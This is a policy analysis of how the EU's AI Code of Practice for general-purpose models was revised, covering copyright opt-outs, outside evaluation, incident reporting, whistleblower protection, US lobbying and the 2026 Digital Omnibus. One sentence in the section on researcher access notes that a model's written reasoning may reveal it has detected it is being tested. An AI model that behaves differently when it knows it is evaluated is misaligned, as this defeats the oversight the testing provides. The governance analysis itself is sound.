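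CCIA Europe said in July that the copyright section had "worsened". The final text was indeed stricter than the third draft on opt-outs, piracy sites and infringing output, and the phrase "reasonable efforts" no longer appears in the chapter. Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* reports that Google still complained of "departures from EU copyright law" when it announced that it would sign. xAI declined to sign this chapter. The Business Software Alliance, by contrast, welcomed the reference to the directive's "well-crafted and balanced" text and data mining exception (BSA, 2025).

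Google's request about effects outside the EU was partly met. The second draft repeated a recital of the Act under which the copyright policy must apply wherever training takes place. The chairs dropped this sentence from the later versions, but the recital remains in the Act. Microsoft got a much shorter preamble in the third draft.

### What rightsholders can find out

The second draft would have required each signatory to publish a summary of its copyright policy, the names of its crawlers and its measures for respecting opt-outs. The third draft dropped these duties. In *From bad to worse*, the picture agencies' association CEPIC called their removal a "serious regression". COMMUNIA approved of other changes but agreed with rightsholders that an opt-out is of little use if they cannot check whether companies respect it.

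COMMUNIA also said that the final text dropped "all public disclosure commitments", but the wording does not support this. The third draft mentioned publication only as an example of how a signatory might inform rightsholders about its crawlers and opt-out measures. In the final text, signatories commit to inform them "by making public such information" and to offer automatic notice of updates. The final text does not restore the commitment to publish a summary of the whole policy, which signatories are still only encouraged to do.

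No published request from Google or Microsoft specifically targets that summary, although Google called public transparency requirements in general excessive. The change also has a legal explanation. COMMUNIA acknowledges that the Act contains only one duty to publish, which covers the summary of training content, but argued that the code could add others if they helped the Act to work properly. The chairs evidently thought so too for two drafts. Lobbying may have changed their minds, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the dataset checks.

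The training summary, which every provider must publish whether or not it signs the code, fills part of the gap. When Parliament approved the Act, creators' organisations asked to be "formally and directly involved" in drafting its template, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025).

The AI Office's early outline required providers to list the top 10 per cent of the internet domains they had scraped, along with "main/large" datasets. COMMUNIA reports that rightsholders and civil society groups wanted complete lists. Providers opposed naming any domains and wanted to decide which datasets counted as large. The final template kept the 10 per cent threshold for larger providers and also covers how they respected opt-outs.

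Under a threshold of this kind, a provider that scraped two million domains would list 200,000 and omit 1.8 million. The list would probably include a large newspaper's site but not a novelist's small personal website. Even a complete list of domains would not give George the title-by-title record she asked for, because one domain can hold thousands of works by different people. Rightsholders can use the summary to decide where to start looking, but it will seldom prove that a company used a particular book or photograph.

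### The chapter in 2026

In September 2026 the European Commission still described the copyright chapter as offering "practical solutions" for meeting the Act's requirements. A month earlier, it had gained the power to fine providers that break those requirements.

Authors' organisations have protested against the law that amended the AI Act in 2026, commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI. In May the European Writers' Council published a statement headed "The Digital Omnibus on AI is running over European values, rights and fairness". Rightsholders may have to wait until August 2027 for the training summaries of models released before August 2025.

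## Outside scrutiny of the most capable models

The safety and security chapter largely determines what outsiders can learn about a company's most capable models. Between the third draft and the final text, the chairs cut some of the information that the AI Office would have received before a release. They also turned a promise not to punish whistleblowers into an example of good practice. But they kept independent testing as the default and made a few reporting duties stricter.

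### What critics and supporters said

The parliamentarians who wrote to the Commission in July 2025 accused it of allowing the last-minute removal of provisions on public transparency and the weakening of those on assessing and mitigating risk, according to IAPP. In the letter, which Axel Voss posted on LinkedIn, they also said the code narrowed the scope of the Act and created legal uncertainty. News of the letter came out on 9 July, a day before the final text, so the members may have been judging a summary.

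The Future Society made a similar complaint about transparency in the joint letter of 4 July. Paul Nemitz and The Future Society's Amin Oueslati had warned in their June article that leading US companies were pressing for "a watered-down Code" (Nemitz and Oueslati). Both documents predate the published text, so their claims need checking against it.

Other policy researchers thought well of the chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it "the clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) argued that the code could play a vital role in global governance despite the disputes over its drafting. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), a brief for the European think tank interface, described it as the world's first major effort of its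 kind. METR, which evaluates advanced models, based a sample policy, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), mainly on the chapter.

These researchers and the critics could both be right, because the researchers were mostly comparing the code with the very little that existed elsewhere, while the critics were comparing it with earlier drafts.

### The third draft against the final text

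The table compares the third draft, which the European Commission published in March 2025, with the final chapter by Samwald and colleagues.

| Subject | Third draft | Final text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | Outsiders assess each systemic risk, with exceptions | Outsiders run model evaluations for each systemic risk, with wider exceptions | Weaker |
| Outside research after release | Free access for researchers | Free access to more material, but not for models that count as "similarly safe" | Stronger on access, weaker on coverage |
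| Company's safety framework | To the AI Office within five business days of an update | To the AI Office within five business days of approval | Unchanged |
| Early assessment of a new model | To the AI Office within four weeks of notification | None | Weaker |
| Model Report | To the AI Office by release | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Weaker |
| Updates to the Model Report | After a material change | Also at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions | Stronger |
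| First report of a serious incident | Within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Unchanged for most incidents, weaker for grave injuries |
| Incident records | Kept for 36 months | Kept for five years | Stronger |
| Whistleblowers | A commitment not to retaliate | Non-retaliation as an example of a healthy risk culture | Weaker |
| Publication | Frameworks, and Model Reports or summaries of them, where necessary | Summaries of both, where necessary, with new exemptions | Weaker |

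The changes are not equally important. The loss of the early assessment matters far more than two extra years of record-keeping.

The parliamentarians' claim about mitigation is harder to settle. To protect models against theft, the third draft required companies to meet at least "SL3", a security level defined by the research organisation RAND, and to work towards the next level if they foresaw stronger attackers. Under the final text, each company sets its own security goal, which must cover at least insiders and professional criminals, whom the text describes as about ten experts with several months and up to €1 million. The final text no longer requires work towards the higher level. However, the third draft offered its specific security measures as illustrations, while signatories to the final text must adopt the listed measures or show that an alternative achieves the same objective.

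### Evaluation by outsiders

In addition to a company's own tests, the final text requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to test the model for each systemic risk before release, unless an exception applies. Independent means having no financial, operational or managerial dependence on the company. The evaluators must also know the subject, keep information secure and agree to protect any trade secrets they need to see.

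The company must give evaluators adequate access, computing power and time. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Where appropriate, evaluators also get a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which shows what criminals could do if they got around the model's refusals.

The third draft required outsiders to carry out "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", but the chairs narrowed this task in the final text, which mentions only model evaluations. An outside team may therefore measure how much a model helps with a cyber-attack without reviewing the company's argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

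A company can skip outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. Under the third draft, any additional capability or new risk scenario ruled out this exception. Under the final text, only material differences count, and a company may disregard small gains in benchmark scores that don't materially increase the risk. For example, a company that added video input to an existing model would have lost the exception under the third draft. Now it keeps the exception unless it can reasonably foresee that video will materially increase the risk.

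The final text also allows companies to claim the exception one risk at a time. If a new model is much better than its predecessor at hacking but no better at biology, outsiders must test its hacking ability but can skip biology. This is a sensible use of their time, provided the company has measured both abilities properly. The company must run its own benchmarks and leave a safety margin for uncertainty.

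Models released before 10 July 2025 can serve as reference models even though they never went through the code's risk assessment. The third draft had the same loophole with a cut-off of 2 May. The loophole shrinks as models improve, because a flagship model released today will score far above anything on sale in mid-2025.

The other exception is for companies that cannot get an evaluator. In the third draft, it applied to companies that "fail to identify" qualified assessors despite their best efforts. In the final text, it applies to those that "fail to appoint" them despite an early search. On a literal reading, a company now qualifies if it finds a suitable team but cannot agree terms with it. However, the chairs lengthened the suggested search from a public call of two weeks to one of 20 business days. The company must also allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether to release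 the model.

WITNESS welcomed the rules on independent adversarial testing and third-party audits, but regretted that "a more robust third‑party evaluation requirement" was missing. These positions are consistent if WITNESS was praising the rules and regretting their exceptions. Some of the praise was too generous, because the final text calls for outside security reviews only where a company's own expertise is inadequate and involves external auditors only "if available". WITNESS also credited the code with publicly accessible documentation of model architecture, but that documentation goes to the authorities on request.

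*GPAI Code of Practice* (Muller and Teilhard De Chardin, 2025), an analysis for the Dutch organisation ALLAI, likewise found that the code now requires outside evaluation but leaves loopholes. The analysis also criticised the idea that a systemic risk can be "acceptable". That idea was already in the third draft, so it was not a late concession. Each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable and must justify them to the AI Office.

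Under the final text, as in the third draft, researchers can apply for free access to a released model and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The final text adds access to the model's written reasoning, where it exists, which may reveal that the model has detected it is being tested. A company may not retaliate against researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and it can normally delay their findings for no more than 30 business days, compared with 30 calendar days in the third draft. The final text also adds an exemption for "similarly safe" models.

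### What the AI Office learns before release

A company must approve its safety framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and send it to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. The Office therefore has the framework about a week before release at the latest. But the framework is a general policy that covers how the company tests models and when it would hold one back, and it contains little about the model about to be released.

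The model-specific assessment in the third draft would have filled this gap by giving the AI Office the company's forecasts of the model's abilities, any test results, the planned safeguards and the risks that might arise during development. If those risks were significant, the company would have had to send updates as training went on. Officials could then have raised concerns while the company could still easily change its plans.

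Microsoft had complained in its paper on the third draft that this assessment would duplicate the Model Report. The chairs had already said in their notes to that draft that they expected "to further streamline these processes" in what they called the fourth draft. They then removed the assessment. Industry influence is likely, because the providers had access, the text changed in their favour, and the complaints about paperwork had come from them in particular. However, the complaint about duplication was reasonable.

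The final text still requires lighter tests at set points during development, but the AI Office does not automatically see the results at the time.

The delay to the Model Report is a smaller loss. The third draft required companies to give the AI Office the full report by the day of release. Under the final text, a company can send it up to 15 business days later if the Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company submits an interim report without delay. The interim report must cover the reasons for releasing the model and any important change in the wider risk landscape, but it need not contain the full test results. The stated purpose of the delay is "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model". This plainly benefits companies, and it is difficult to see a safety reason for it.

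However, the report has become more useful. Unlike the third draft, the final text requires a company to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and to supply more if the AI Office asks. Officials can use these samples to check whether a test measured what the company thinks it measured.

The chairs also restored a requirement that they had removed in March after complaints from providers. When a company reviews its framework, at least once a year, it must record any cases in which it failed to follow the framework, and the reasons. The third draft would have required the company to send its framework reviews to the AI Office, but the final text does not.

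In both versions, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable. The AI Office can challenge that decision afterwards but has no veto before release.

### Incidents and publication

The deadlines for a first incident report barely changed from the third draft. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. In the third draft, the ten-day deadline applied to "grave harm to a person's physical integrity", so a company now has five more days to report a grave injury that isn't fatal.

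Other changes were mixed. The chairs deleted the word "immediately" from each deadline, although the commitment still requires reports "without undue delay". The deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach used to run from when the company learned of the incident, and it now runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. But the company must now report breaches and infrastructure failures even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused them. On the whole, the incident rules do not support the claim that companies gutted the chapter.

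The parliamentarians were right that the final text reduced public transparency, but most of the reduction had already come in March, with the third draft. The second draft had required companies to publish their frameworks and Model Reports, or equivalent documents, with redactions. In the third, the chairs limited this requirement to cases where publication was necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They said they wanted to bring the text closer to the AI Act, which contains no general duty to publish safety reports.

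In July the chairs kept that condition and further reduced what companies must publish. A company can now publish a summary of its framework instead of the full text. Its public summary of a Model Report no longer has to explain why the company decided to release the model. If the model counts as "similarly safe", the company does not have to publish a summary of the report.

### Whistleblowers and Commitment 8

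The third draft had a separate commitment "to not retaliating against any worker" who gave the authorities information about systemic risks. It also required companies to tell staff every year about an AI Office mailbox for such reports, if one existed. In the final text, non-retaliation comes under Commitment 8, which covers who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. Measure 8.3 requires a company to promote "a healthy risk culture" and lists not retaliating as the last of seven indicators of one.

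The new wording is broader than the old, ruling out demotion, legal action, bad evaluations and a hostile work environment. But the indicators are only examples, joined by "and/or", so a company could point to staff surveys and busy internal reporting channels instead. A worker relying on the new measure therefore has to argue about the company's culture, whereas the old commitment was a clear promise they could have quoted.

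The EU's 2019 directive also protects whistleblowers, and the code leaves it untouched. Some participants had worried that repeating parts of the directive in the code would create legal confusion, so the chairs moved the reference to it into a recital in the third draft. They kept the separate promise because others feared that the directive did not cover providers with fewer than 50 employees. The worry about confusion therefore does not explain why they demoted the promise in July. The directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, so it may not cover someone who reports a dangerous model that breaches no law.

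The rest of Commitment 8 sets out four jobs: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, monitoring how well that is done, and giving independent assurance that risk management works. A company meets the first measure if, for instance, a board committee handles oversight and a chief risk officer with no responsibility for product development handles monitoring. The third draft gave companies the easier option of following one of several general risk management standards instead. The chairs removed that option, but they also dropped the requirement that internal auditors be organisationally independent of executive management.

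More than a year later, it was still unclear what all this requires. On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published a study of the question, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. It covers how companies should interpret Commitment 8 and what they should do first. It interprets the measures by their wording, context and purpose, compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, on the four jobs. The study concentrates on that measure because "the need for clarification is greatest here". It treats the measure on risk culture in less depth, although whistleblowers would have to rely on that one.

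### One release and one incident

Suppose a company releases a new model on Monday 1 March 2027. It considers the model "similarly safe" to its predecessor for every systemic risk, so no outsiders test it. A month later, criminals use the model to break into a hospital's computer network. The company learns on 6 April that its model was involved and resolves the incident on 31 May. If it uses all the time the final text allows, and the AI Office accepts a late Model Report, events unfold like this:

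| Date | What happens | Who learns of it under the code |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February | The company sends in its safety framework | AI Office |
| 1 March | The company releases the model and sends an interim report with its reasons | AI Office |
| 22 March | The company sends the full Model Report, with test results and its case for the exception | AI Office |
| 1 April | Criminals break into the hospital's network | Nobody yet |
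| 11 April | The company sends a first report on the harm, the events and the model's role | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| 9 May | The company sends an intermediate report | The same |
| 30 July | The company sends its final report, with an analysis of the root cause | The same |

On 1 March, the AI Office would learn from the interim report that no outside evaluators had informed the decision. But it might wait another three weeks to see the evidence that the model was similarly safe, and by then many customers would be using it. If that evidence was poor, officials would have ten days to notice before the attack.

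The code would not require the company to tell the public anything at any stage. The exception that let the company skip an outside evaluation also lets it avoid publishing a summary of the Model Report and giving researchers free access. The hospital might find out from the company or the police, or under other laws, but the code does not require anyone to tell it.

The attack would require the company to reconsider. If it showed that the predecessor had never been a safe reference model either, the company would have six months to find another or complete all the steps it had skipped, including the outside evaluation. The evaluators might not finish until the autumn, more than half a year after the release.

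Under the third draft, the AI Office would have received the full report by 1 March, and independent researchers could have started testing the model that day, though they might still have missed the weakness. The final text would also have allowed researchers to test the model after its release if the company had relied on the exception for a failed search.

### The case for the final wording

The chairs had good reasons for some of this flexibility. In their notes to the third draft, they said they were still concerned that there were too few mature evaluators. They responded with a grace period until November 2025, which is no longer in the final text. Without some exception, a shortage of evaluators could block a release even if the company had met every other requirement. The shortage is also the best argument for excusing models that barely differ from their predecessors, since a team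 retesting a minor update is unavailable to test a more dangerous model. But it is not a reason to exempt those same models from publishing a summary.

Other limits exist for security reasons, because an outside team with access to a model's parameters, or to a version without safeguards, is one more target for thieves. Providers had called such deep access a "red line", but the final text still allows it for evaluators where appropriate. The company must weigh the security risk, and contractors who could reach unreleased parameters are subject to background checks. This is a reasonable compromise. However, security is a poor reason to delay a report to the AI Office, because the Office must keep it confidential and the company has to hand it over within weeks anyway.

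The field also changes quickly. A detailed test written into the code in 2025 might be useless by 2027, so the chairs often required "appropriate" measures or the "state of the art". The final text defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, and signatories accept that the chapter must be read in light of its purpose. These terms can become more demanding as better methods appear, without a redraft. But each company makes the first judgement about what the terms require, and a lenient judgement will stand unless the AI Office has the staff and evidence to contest it.

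## Pressure from Washington and the campaign for a pause

The US government sent the Commission written objections to the code in April 2025, between the third draft and the final text. European companies and some EU governments were also asking for relief, and the Commission had already promised to cut red tape, so the timing alone is not enough to conclude that the chairs softened the code to please Washington.

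### Vance's speech and the tariff threat

On 11 February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to extracts in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025). He also accused foreign governments of "tightening the screws" on American technology firms, the Los Angeles Times reported in *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). More than 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration on responsible AI, but the United States did not.

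Ten days later President Trump issued a memorandum, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines* (Federal Register, 2025), that threatened tariffs against governments whose taxes or regulations put a "discriminatory" or "disproportionate" burden on American companies. Two of its seven instructions to officials concern digital services taxes, such as those in France and Italy, and others cover foreign regulation more generally. Trump also ordered an inquiry into whether EU or British practices undermined free speech, but did not mention AI.

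Trump's tariff threat was broad enough to cover the AI Act. He told officials to consider any foreign practice that could make an American company "jeopardize its intellectual property", and companies had been complaining that the code would expose their trade secrets. He also wanted a procedure for businesses to report foreign rules that hurt them. The code carries no fines, but a developer that breaks the Act's rules for general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 per cent of annual sales. A large fine on an American company might therefore have led Trump to impose a tariff in return.

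### The April letter

In April the US Mission to the EU, Washington's diplomatic office in Brussels, wrote to the Commission about the third draft. The letter was not public, so press reports are the only evidence of what the Mission asked for. The reports agree that the Mission objected to the draft but differ on how far its objections went.

*US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reported on 25 April that the Mission had also written to several European governments and opposed adopting the code in its current form. Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025) cites an unnamed person who said that the Mission called the code excessively burdensome and asked the EU to pause the phased introduction of the entire AI Act unless the American concerns were met.

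Politico obtained the letter, and Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that it had arrived. Haeck (2025), in *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*, quotes the Mission's complaint that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act" and its wish for changes "to better enable AI innovation". The objection to the third draft is therefore well documented. Haeck does not mention a request to suspend the Act, and the only evidence for one is a single anonymous source.

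Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* cites Bloomberg's story but gives a stronger version, in which the Mission insisted on the code's withdrawal rather than asking the Commission not to adopt the current draft.

Neither Bloomberg nor Haeck names a specific measure that the Mission wanted the chairs to change. The arguments Haeck quotes were familiar. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft also complained of provisions "beyond AI Act requirements". The Mission may have taken this argument from American companies, but European trade associations were also making it by then.

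### European companies ask for a delay

European companies campaigned most visibly for a delay. MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (1 July 2025) summarises an appeal by technology executives, founders and investors who wanted to pause the Act until it was legally clear. They cited the code's lateness and a warning from Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, that Europe could fall behind.

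On 3 July, the EU AI Champions Initiative made a bigger appeal in an open letter headed "Stop the Clock". It asked the Commission to postpone for two years both the duties for general-purpose models, due to start the next month, and the rules for high-risk AI systems, due in August 2026. High-risk systems are finished products used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, or as safety parts in machines and medical devices.

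The initiative's website lists 58 signatories. They include executives from Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Carrefour, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Philips, Siemens Energy and TotalEnergies, several start-up associations, the sugar producer Südzucker and the puzzle maker Ravensburger. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* counted nearly 50 chief executives when the letter came out, so some names may be later additions. The signatories were European, but General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, leads the initiative.

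Most of these companies use AI but do not develop general-purpose models, so the code would not have applied to them. They had more to gain from a delay to the high-risk rules. Mistral was the main exception, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, signed. Three days earlier, Nemitz and Oueslati had cited an interview in which Mensch said Europe's key problem was its fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, not regulation.

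Some governments also wanted a delay. Poland suggested a pause at a ministers' meeting on 5 June, and the Czech Republic wanted at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* (2025). American companies, including Alphabet and Meta, pressed for a delay of years, as Citizen Digital's *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules* reports. The Commission would have heard much the same request whether it was trying to please its own industry and member states or was worried about Washington.

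### How the Commission answered

The Commission did not publicly give way to the American letter, and Agence Europe reported in late April that it would not back down on the code. Days later, it missed the legal deadline of 2 May. An AI Office official told Euronews that many participants had asked for a longer consultation (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*). CCIA, the technology trade association, blamed the delay on months of debate about proposals that went beyond the Act.

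The dates partly support the official's account. The chairs published the third draft 55 days after comments on the second closed on 15 January. Comments on the third closed on 30 March, only 33 days before the deadline, so the chairs would probably have missed it even without the letter. But they took 102 days, nearly twice as long as in the previous round. Consultation may not explain all of that time, since the Commission was also trying to win companies' signatures during those months.

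Regnier answered the European companies on 4 July, the day after their open letter. He ruled out a pause, a grace period or any attempt to "stop the clock", and pointed to the deadlines in the Act, according to Foo (2025), in *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*. This was firmer than the earlier position of Commissioner Virkkunen, who was planning to decide by the end of August whether to pause the Act if standards and guidelines were not ready, according to RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act*.

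The refusal left some room for later concessions. Another Commission spokesperson said that "all options remain open" for a planned package to simplify the EU's digital laws, according to IAPP. Regnier also indicated that the Commission was considering delaying the code's implementation until the end of 2025. The AI Office then promised to be lenient with signatories until August 2026, which gave companies that signed something close to a grace period.

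The duties for general-purpose models then began on schedule in August.

### The trade deal of summer 2025

Trump and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced a trade deal in Scotland in late July. The two sides set out the terms on 21 August in the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), which is not legally binding (German Marshall Fund, 2025). They promised to "address unjustified digital trade barriers" without defining the term. The EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telecoms operators for carrying their traffic. Both sides ruled out customs duties on electronic transmissions.

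The AI Act does not appear in the statement. The EU did agree to work on American concerns about its deforestation law, its carbon levy on imports and its corporate sustainability rules, so any open concession on the AI Act would probably have been included too.

Washington could still cite the phrase about digital barriers later. According to Chatham House, the US Commerce Secretary did not rule out further talks on what the secretary called the EU's "attack on our tech companies". Hopes of a deal may have made the Commission more cautious before July, but the joint statement came six weeks after the final text, so it is not evidence that they did.

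### What changed after the letter

The April letter could not have influenced the third draft, which the European Commission published on 11 March. By then the chairs had already moved discrimination off the list of required risks, stopped requiring companies to publish a summary of their copyright policy, and limited the publication of safety reports. Critics objected to these changes as much as to anything in the final text. On 26 March, about a month before the press learned of the letter, Fortune reported that lawmakers feared concessions to the Trump administration.

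The third draft came out four weeks after Vance's speech and 18 days after Trump's memorandum, but the chairs had probably done much of the work before the memorandum appeared on 21 February. Comments on the second draft had closed on 15 January, five days before Trump took office, and the Commission had planned to publish the third in the week of 17 February. The Commission announced the delay on the same day as the memorandum, but the timing is not suspicious because the draft was already due that week.

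Between March and July, the chairs loosened some parts of the code and tightened others. They dropped the early assessment of new models, gave companies more time for their Model Reports and widened the exceptions to outside evaluation. These changes fit the Mission's request for a code closer to the Act. But the chairs also made the copyright chapter stricter on opt-outs and piracy sites, and put fundamental rights back among the types of risk that companies must consider. The US administration, which found the code too burdensome, is unlikely to have asked for either change. The chairs also kept outside evaluation as the default, although the Act does not require it.

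The formula for measuring how far a text moved toward a lobbying group requires knowing the group's position. The US Mission's known positions are only general. It opposed adopting the third draft as it stood and including elements from outside the Act. The chairs revised the draft, but they had planned to do so before the Mission's letter arrived, and in their March notes they had already promised to streamline the safety rules. Companies had also asked for this kind of simplification. The letter may have strengthened the case for it, but every known change in the final text can be explained without the letter.

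American pressure could also have worked indirectly, by making US companies less willing to sign. The AI Office official told Kroet that the companies' attitude had not changed when the administration did and that they were still "very proactive". The official was in a position to notice any new reluctance, but also had a reason to play it down.

### The Commission's turn to competitiveness

The Commission had its own reasons to want a lighter code. At the Paris summit where Vance spoke, von der Leyen said, "we have to cut red tape and we will", according to the Los Angeles Times. This policy predated the summit. The "Stop the Clock" signatories appealed to Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, whose report on Europe's competitiveness came out in September 2024, two months before Trump's election. Haeck writes that the US Mission "piggybacked" on the Commission's shift towards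 innovation.

Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, one of the code's sharpest critics, gave a similar account. When he presented the group's investigation in April 2025, he blamed the Commission's "obsession with 'simplification' and 'competitiveness'" for "opening the door to aggressive Big Tech lobbying" (quoted by Kroet).

The turn to competitiveness fits the dates better than the American letter does, because it can explain both the March draft and the July text. But the Commission did not write the code, and the independent chairs could have ignored its priorities. Those priorities could have influenced the text only through the AI Office or the chairs' own wish to write something companies would sign. Nemitz and Oueslati thought some in the EU wanted Big Tech's signatures both to look friendly to innovation and to "calm transatlantic woes". That is plausible, but they give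 no evidence to distinguish the two motives.

The Commission's next steps on the AI Act give a rough indication of whether it mainly wanted to appease Washington or to help European industry. To appease Washington, it should have relaxed the rules for general-purpose models, since many of the largest providers are American. It had more reason to start with the high-risk rules if its main aim was to help European industry, because those rules affect manufacturers, banks and employers.

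### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the rules on online tracking, cybersecurity and data sharing. Parliament and the member states separated the AI part and passed it first, because the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems would otherwise have begun to apply in August 2026.

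The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that resulted, give the official reasons. Technical standards for high-risk systems and the national bodies that would check compliance were both late, which made the burden on companies "heavier than expected". The legislators said they could ease this burden without reducing protection. The late standards are a good reason to postpone the high-risk rules, since companies would have had to prepare before knowing what the standards required, but a poor reason for permanent changes, such as a weaker duty to make sure that staff understand AI.

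Campaign groups saw the package as a gift to technology companies. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), published in January, sets the Commission's proposals beside lobbying papers and finds many matches. It makes three points about the AI Act:

- **Registration.** Companies can decide for themselves that a system in a sensitive area is not high-risk, but they had to enter it in a public database. The Commission proposed to drop this requirement. DOT Europe had asked for exactly that, and DigitalEurope, another industry association, wanted no registration at all.
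- **Delay.** The Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules. DigitalEurope had asked it to wait until at least 12 months after the standards were ready, while Meta wanted to pause the whole Act.
- **Sensitive data.** The Commission proposed to let more companies use data on matters such as ethnicity or health to find and correct bias. Google had asked for this to cover all AI systems and general-purpose models.

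This is the preference-attainment method, which has the usual weakness of counting agreement as influence. The two groups also looked mainly for matches with the companies' requests and do not say how many requests failed. They write that the campaign for a delay "has clearly paid off" and credit the Trump administration and Big Tech. But Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and several governments had also wanted a delay, and the Commission did not propose the pause of the whole Act that Meta wanted.

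One of the matches on data protection is looser than the groups suggest. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse people's requests for their own data where answering would take "disproportionate effort". The Commission proposed allowing refusal where a person "abuses" the right of access, which is a different test. On automated decisions, the groups themselves conclude that lobbying by the insurance industry, not Big Tech, seems to have been decisive, although this finding does not suit their main argument.

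### What the legislators adopted in 2026

European industry was prominent in the negotiations. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz backed looser rules for industrial AI, and Siemens called for an end to "double regulation" of products already covered by their own safety laws, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. Talks broke down over those products in April 2026, but negotiators reached a deal in May. Critics said Europe was caving in to Big Tech, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Council, Parliament agree to water down AI Act*.

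The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. The table compares some of the main requests with the result, as described in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) and the law's recitals.

| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone the high-risk rules | DigitalEurope, "Stop the Clock" signatories | Postponed by 16 months, or 12 for AI in regulated products |
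| Postpone the duties for general-purpose models | "Stop the Clock" signatories | Not postponed |
| Allow sensitive data in bias checks on all systems and models | Google | Allowed where strictly necessary, with safeguards |
| Reduce overlap with product safety laws | Siemens, with support from Merz | Machinery no longer under the full high-risk rules, and a power to limit other overlaps |

The "Stop the Clock" signatories had asked for a 24-month pause. The law delayed the rules for most high-risk systems by 16 months and did not delay those for general-purpose models. White & Case's list of key changes does not include the end of registration, which the two campaign groups had attacked most strongly.

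The new rule on sensitive data affects the dispute about discrimination because it gives companies that develop general-purpose models a clearer legal basis for using data such as ethnicity to check whether their models treat people unequally. The conditions for high-risk systems, listed in Inside Privacy's *EU AI Act Update*, are fairly strict. A company may use sensitive data only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and it must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. According to the recitals, the same safeguards apply to other systems and models. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl object that such corrections often don't work and give companies an excuse to collect more data. The rule gives Google what it asked for, but it also partly satisfies those who wanted providers to test their models for bias.

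Other changes were not concessions to large technology companies. The legislators banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. They also extended the AI Office's supervision to AI products built by the same company as the underlying model, and to AI on the largest online platforms. This extension does not amount to deregulation, although those companies may prefer one supervisor in Brussels to authorities in 27 countries.

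The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates. Officials had argued for delay mainly because standards were missing, but that argument was much weaker for these models because the code had been available since July 2025. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission's powers to enforce these duties also began on time, in August 2026. If the US Mission did ask the EU to pause the whole Act, it did not get a pause on the part that matters most to American model developers. European manufacturers, who had wanted the high-risk rules postponed, gained considerably more.

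## Refusing to sign: Meta, xAI and enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's duties apply to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, but signing the code is voluntary. The Commission wanted signatures, which gave the companies bargaining power. Meta did not sign, xAI signed one of the code's three chapters, and most of the other large American developers signed the whole text.

### Why refusing gives a company leverage

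If the largest providers reject a voluntary code, it covers few of the models people use and looks like a failure for the officials and experts who spent a year on it. Drafters therefore have a reason to drop a measure that a large provider says it cannot accept. Providers have more leverage together, because a single absentee looks like an exception. The ten associations made this kind of collective threat in May 2025, when they warned that companies might not sign.

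The credibility of a threat not to sign depends on what refusal would cost. A provider outside the code has to show that its own methods meet the Act's requirements equally well, which Nemitz and Oueslati say takes extensive effort. Suppose following the code would cost a company €10 million a year and proving compliance another way would cost €14 million. If the drafters added measures costing €3 million, the company would still sign, even if it had threatened not to. But the drafters do not know the €14 million figure, so they cannot tell whether such a threat is a bluff.

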